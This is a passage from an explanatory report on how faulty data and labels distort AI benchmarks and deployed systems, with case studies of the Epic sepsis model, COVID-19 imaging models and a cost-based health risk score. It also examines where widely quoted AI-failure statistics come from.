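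Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used AI agents to audit 168 benchmarks. They report that removing faulty tasks changed model rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Faulty tasks also affect rankings on database-query benchmarks, according to work cited in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). This is unsurprising, since Zhu and Kang had to correct many training examples in BIRD, one such benchmark.

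Developers often act on differences much smaller than these error rates. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, while at least 16% of the tasks were faulty. In the trial by Kaddour and colleagues, half a point separated RHO-LOSS from standard training. If 5% of answer keys are wrong and one model reproduces 20 percentage points more of them than another, the wrong keys give it an advantage of about one point. A team that trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that leads by half a point may have used the compute for the other nine to make a choice that wrong labels decided. None of these auditors measured how often this happens.

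Checking labels can help rank two models correctly and takes little work, whereas training more versions doesn't help. If both models give the same answer to a question, correcting its label changes their scores equally, so only questions they answer differently can affect which one ranks higher. If a test of 1,000 questions has 60 of these, an expert who needs five minutes for each can check them in five hours.

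### Where audits go wrong

Many auditors check only the items that a model got wrong, which distorts the error rate in both directions. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all of which o3 had difficulty with, and found that 59.4% were faulty, a rate that can't be applied to the whole test. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives the organisation's earlier estimate of 5–10% and its current rating of the test as "Flawed". Checking only failures also misses every wrong answer that the model reproduced, and these errors distort rankings the most.

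Reviewers also disagree about which test items are faulty. A researcher and several AI agents reviewed the flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found 200 broken, compared with 249 for the engineers. The differences are larger where people can reasonably hold different views. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used AI judges from three companies to review human choices between pairs of chatbot replies in a widely used test set. One judge called 191 of the labels wrong, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Such questions may have no single right answer, in which case an auditor who changes a label replaces one opinion with another. Zhai and colleagues instead set aside the 689 exam questions that they could not settle.

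Human checks of AI auditors can cover very few cases. In the MedCalc audit, physicians agreed with the AI in all seven cases they reviewed, but that would still happen about one time in twenty if the true rate of agreement were 65%.

An auditor can estimate how many errors flagging missed by also checking a random sample of unflagged items. Northcutt and colleagues did this for ImageNet, where experts found errors in 41% of flagged images and 16% of unflagged ones. A newer method flags items by comparing many models' answers while estimating the models' abilities. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the items this method flagged were wrongly labelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

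## Failures in deployed systems and reports from practitioners

An auditor can check a test set by comparing each label with a more reliable one. Checking a deployed model is harder, because people act on its predictions and change the outcomes that would have shown whether it was right. Still, outside researchers have linked failures in a few medical models to faults in the data.

### A sepsis alarm trained on billing codes

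In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model did far worse than Epic had reported, with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in this earlier study, at standard alert thresholds, the model caught 33% of sepsis patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, which is about seven false alarms for every correct one.

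The labels were partly at fault because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that this definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins, which matters because an alarm is most useful before doctors notice anything. A model trained to predict billing codes can score well on a test that uses the same codes and still miss patients whom a doctor would want to find.

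One possible cause of the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order gives the doctor little new information.

Bad labels may not be the whole explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan's hospital treats many complicated cases, so the model might have done badly there even with perfect labels. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

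Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems while the original ran silently in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic had addressed earlier criticisms of the method, replaced a logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients, which all four did. Because these changes came together, the comparison can't show whether better data caused the improvement. In August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

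The labels in the new test also have weaknesses. A patient counted as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that doctors missed counted as healthy. An alert can also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new model went live, so this effect was probably small. The researchers did not measure the new model's effect on deaths. The accuracy figures for the first version don't show how many patients it harmed, because doctors will have recognised some of the cases it missed.

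### When the blood count is missing

Missing values also caused a failure in the 2026 test. The new model's scores vary too much in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, so Epic recommends ignoring them. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count therefore had no usable score beforehand. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these patients when they calculated accuracy. The last column of the table counts them as missed cases.

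| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of the remaining cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count | Share of all these cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
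| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood, so the same model has more missing lab results at some than at others. Retraining can't supply results the laboratory hasn't produced yet. The alert threshold doesn't transfer between hospitals either. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of even the remaining cases.

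Many of the false alarms have little to do with data quality. Sepsis is rare, so even a fairly accurate model mostly flags patients who don't have it. Measured performance also depends on whether one scores hospital stays or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per individual prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

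### COVID-19 models and images of uncertain origin

In 2020 researchers published hundreds of models that used chest X-rays and CT scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, searched for all such papers from January to early October of that year. They found 2,212, kept 319 after reading the relevant ones in full, and examined 61 in detail. They judged none of the 61 models to be of potential clinical use, although the reported accuracies of some X-ray models were 88% to 99%.

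Many of the images came from public collections that anyone could contribute to, so researchers could not know whether a patient labelled "COVID-19" had the disease. In a few private datasets, the diagnosis was based on the scans themselves, so any misreading became a wrong label. Some teams used X-rays of children as the comparison group, so a network could score well by telling children from adults, much as other networks learned to recognise hospitals. One team tested its model on a supposedly external dataset that contained the model's training data.

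Bad data was only one of the problems. Roberts and colleagues rated just 6 of the 61 papers as having a low risk of bias in their choice of patients, and just 10 in their analysis. Common faults in the analysis were too few COVID-19 patients and reliance on a single test set. At least 45 papers had a high or unclear risk on both counts. A further 258 papers had already failed the quality screening, often because they did not explain how the researchers had chosen the final model. Roberts and colleagues made recommendations for dataset builders, model developers and reviewers. They did not retrain any of the models on better data, so their review can't show how many would have worked with it.

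### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Better records would have improved the labels in both of these cases, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a fault that checking the records would not have revealed. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The team studied a widely used score that was trained to predict each patient's health-care costs. Cost is a proxy label, a stand-in for something harder to measure, in this case illness.

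Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 worth of care, but one has trouble getting to a clinic and receives only $6,000 worth. Both cost labels are accurate, and a model that predicts them perfectly gives the patient who received less care a lower score. If extra help goes to everyone with predicted costs above $8,000, only the other patient gets it.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern by race. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The researchers estimated that a corrected score without this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

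The link between data and harm is clearer here than in the other two cases, because the researchers could compare the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in the same patients. As with the billing codes, a test set with the same kind of label would not have exposed the problem. The cost labels had a systematic error when used to decide who needs help, although they would be right for a hospital planning its budget. For that reason, one could also argue that the data were fine and the developers had chosen the wrong goal.

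### How early data faults surface late

Interviews give less detail about each system, but they can cover projects that were never tested by outsiders. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people in India (23), the United States (16), and East and West Africa (14) who build AI for fields such as health, farming, road safety and wildlife conservation. They use "data cascade" to mean a chain of events in which an early data problem causes growing trouble later. They report that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a given project.

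| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a changeable physical world | 54.7% | Harm to the people the system served, complete model failure, abandoned projects |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Harm to the people the system served, costly repetition of work |
| Conflicting incentives among developers and partners | 32.1% | Costly repetition, a switch to new data, abandoned projects |
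| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Discarded datasets, wasted time |

Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always did so after release. For example, eye disease detection models trained on clean images failed on images with small specks of dust. Traffic cameras caused similar trouble when the weather moved them slightly. This fits the experiments of Budach and colleagues, in which missing values did the most damage when they occurred only in the test data. Developers had few ways to notice such problems early because they tracked the accuracy of the whole system but did not measure data quality separately. A few teams monitored their incoming data or deliberately added noisy images to the training set.

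Another team, in India, built a model to predict where poachers would strike. When rangers disputed the predicted locations, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from their data. Following the predictions could have concentrated patrols in the wrong places and left other areas open to poachers.

Interviewees said such faults persist because work on models is rewarded with publications and jobs, clients are reluctant to pay for careful data collection, and university courses use small, clean datasets. Yet 74% of interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

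The figure of 92% counts people, not projects ruined by bad data, and a cascade could be anything from wasted effort to harm to patients. Sambasivan and colleagues found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, asked them mainly about data, relied on what they reported, and chose fields in which good data are scarce. The interviews are more useful for showing how a fault passes from one group of people to the next, because developers in very different fields described similar sequences.

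### Bad data or bad management

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, interviewed data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Data was one of five categories of cause in the industry interviews, along with leadership, decisions by technical staff, too little investment in infrastructure, and immature technology.

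These categories overlap. One leadership failure in the report is that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring their data. A project that runs out of money while its engineers are still correcting records would fit either category. Over 50 people participated, according to Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check*. Most were engineers without management roles, who may be quicker to blame leaders than their own work.

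In this research, 84% of interviewees named leadership problems as the main cause of AI failures. Dataconomy misreports this as leadership causing 84% of failures. Leadership could be the most common cause and still account for only 40% of failed projects, for example.

Other researchers also emphasise causes besides data. The University of Queensland's *Question the hype* describes a review of failed projects, which found that most failures were unrelated to how well the data science performed. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, the engineering professor Arvind Karunakaran points to problems in the first interactions between developers and other employees.

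Larger surveys leave the failure rate unclear. According to TechRepublic's *Generative AI Projects Fail Amid High Costs and Risks*, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 2,770 companies and found that 70% had moved no more than 30% of their generative AI experiments into production. Companies run experiments partly to find out what isn't worth pursuing, so many of the experiments that hadn't reached production may not be failures.

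Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 353 data and AI leaders. Organisations that reported success with AI spent up to four times as large a share of revenue on "foundations" as those that reported poor results. These foundations include staff skills and change management as well as data quality, so the figure doesn't isolate spending on data. Organisations may also invest more in data after an early success, or better management may lead to both the investment and the success.

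### Where the well-known figures come from

The claim that 85% of AI projects fail goes back to a forecast by Gartner (2018) that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would produce "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. A project can produce some wrong results without failing, and data was only one of the three causes. Gartner gave no method for the figure, and at the time only 4% of the chief information officers in its survey had put AI into use. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that later writers misread the forecast as a failure rate. The similar figure of 80% that journalists attribute to RAND comes from earlier estimates that RAND cited without measuring a failure rate itself.

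*Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data (2020)* traces the history of the claim that they do. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that collecting and preparing data took 50% to 80% of their time, based on interviews and expert estimates. Two years later CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling and cleaning, asked data scientists what they spent the most time doing. For 60% it was cleaning and organising data, and for 19% it was collecting data. A Forbes article, which Guess quotes, added these figures up and presented them as shares of working time. The article put the sample at about 80 people.

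The share of people who name a task as their most time-consuming can be much higher than the share of their time spent on it. If every data scientist spent 40% of the week cleaning data and 30% on each of two other tasks, all of them would name cleaning. ADTmag's *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most* (2016) correctly reported the answers as shares of respondents and noted CrowdFlower's commercial interest.

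Surveys that asked about time directly got figures lower than 80%. In a 2018 survey by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, respondents put cleaning at 15% of a typical project and gathering data at 11%. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* reports a survey by the software company Anaconda that put preparation, including loading the data, at about 45%. In Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science*, a survey with 3,493 participants, the figure was about 38%. These surveys describe their questions and are better evidence than the 80% figure, though they all rely on people's estimates of their own time. Not all of this time is wasted, since people also learn what is in a dataset by cleaning it.

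Gartner's most quoted recent forecast, from *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025), is that through 2026, organisations will abandon 60% of AI projects that lack "AI-ready" data. Companies that sell related products often make the forecast sound more general. For example, brightfin's *Unlock AI Success* invites readers to download a guide so that their project won't be among the 60%.

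Gartner surveyed 1,203 data management leaders about their practices and found that 63% of organisations lacked the right data management for AI or were unsure whether they had it. But it did not explain how it arrived at its 60% forecast. Even if 63% of all projects lacked suitable data, the forecast would imply that about 38% of all projects would be abandoned, whether because of their data or for any other reason.

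No one appears to have published a check of the forecast, which runs to the end of 2026. To check it properly, researchers would have to classify each project's data as ready or not before anyone knew the outcome, because people are likely to call data unready after a project has failed. They would also need the abandonment rate for projects with ready data. If companies abandoned 55% of those, lack of ready data would explain very little.

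An earlier Gartner forecast was only loosely confirmed. Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025, because of poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later put the actual figure at 50% or more and listed the same four causes. It refers to "hundreds" of implementations but doesn't describe how Gartner chose them or what counted as abandonment. It lists lack of business value first among the failure points and unready data second, but doesn't give the share of failures due to either. Gartner had already published the figure of "more than 50%" in *The Top 10 Reasons Why GenAI Projects Fail* (2025) in June 2025, six months before the forecast period ended.

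### Failed projects and compute

None of these surveys counted training runs, so they give no estimate of the compute that bad data wastes. The number of failed projects would be a poor substitute, because many companies build on an existing language model and train nothing themselves, and abandoning such a project wastes almost no training compute. The harm a model does is also a poor guide to the compute used to train it. Hundreds of hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model, but it was a logistic regression, which takes very little compute to train.
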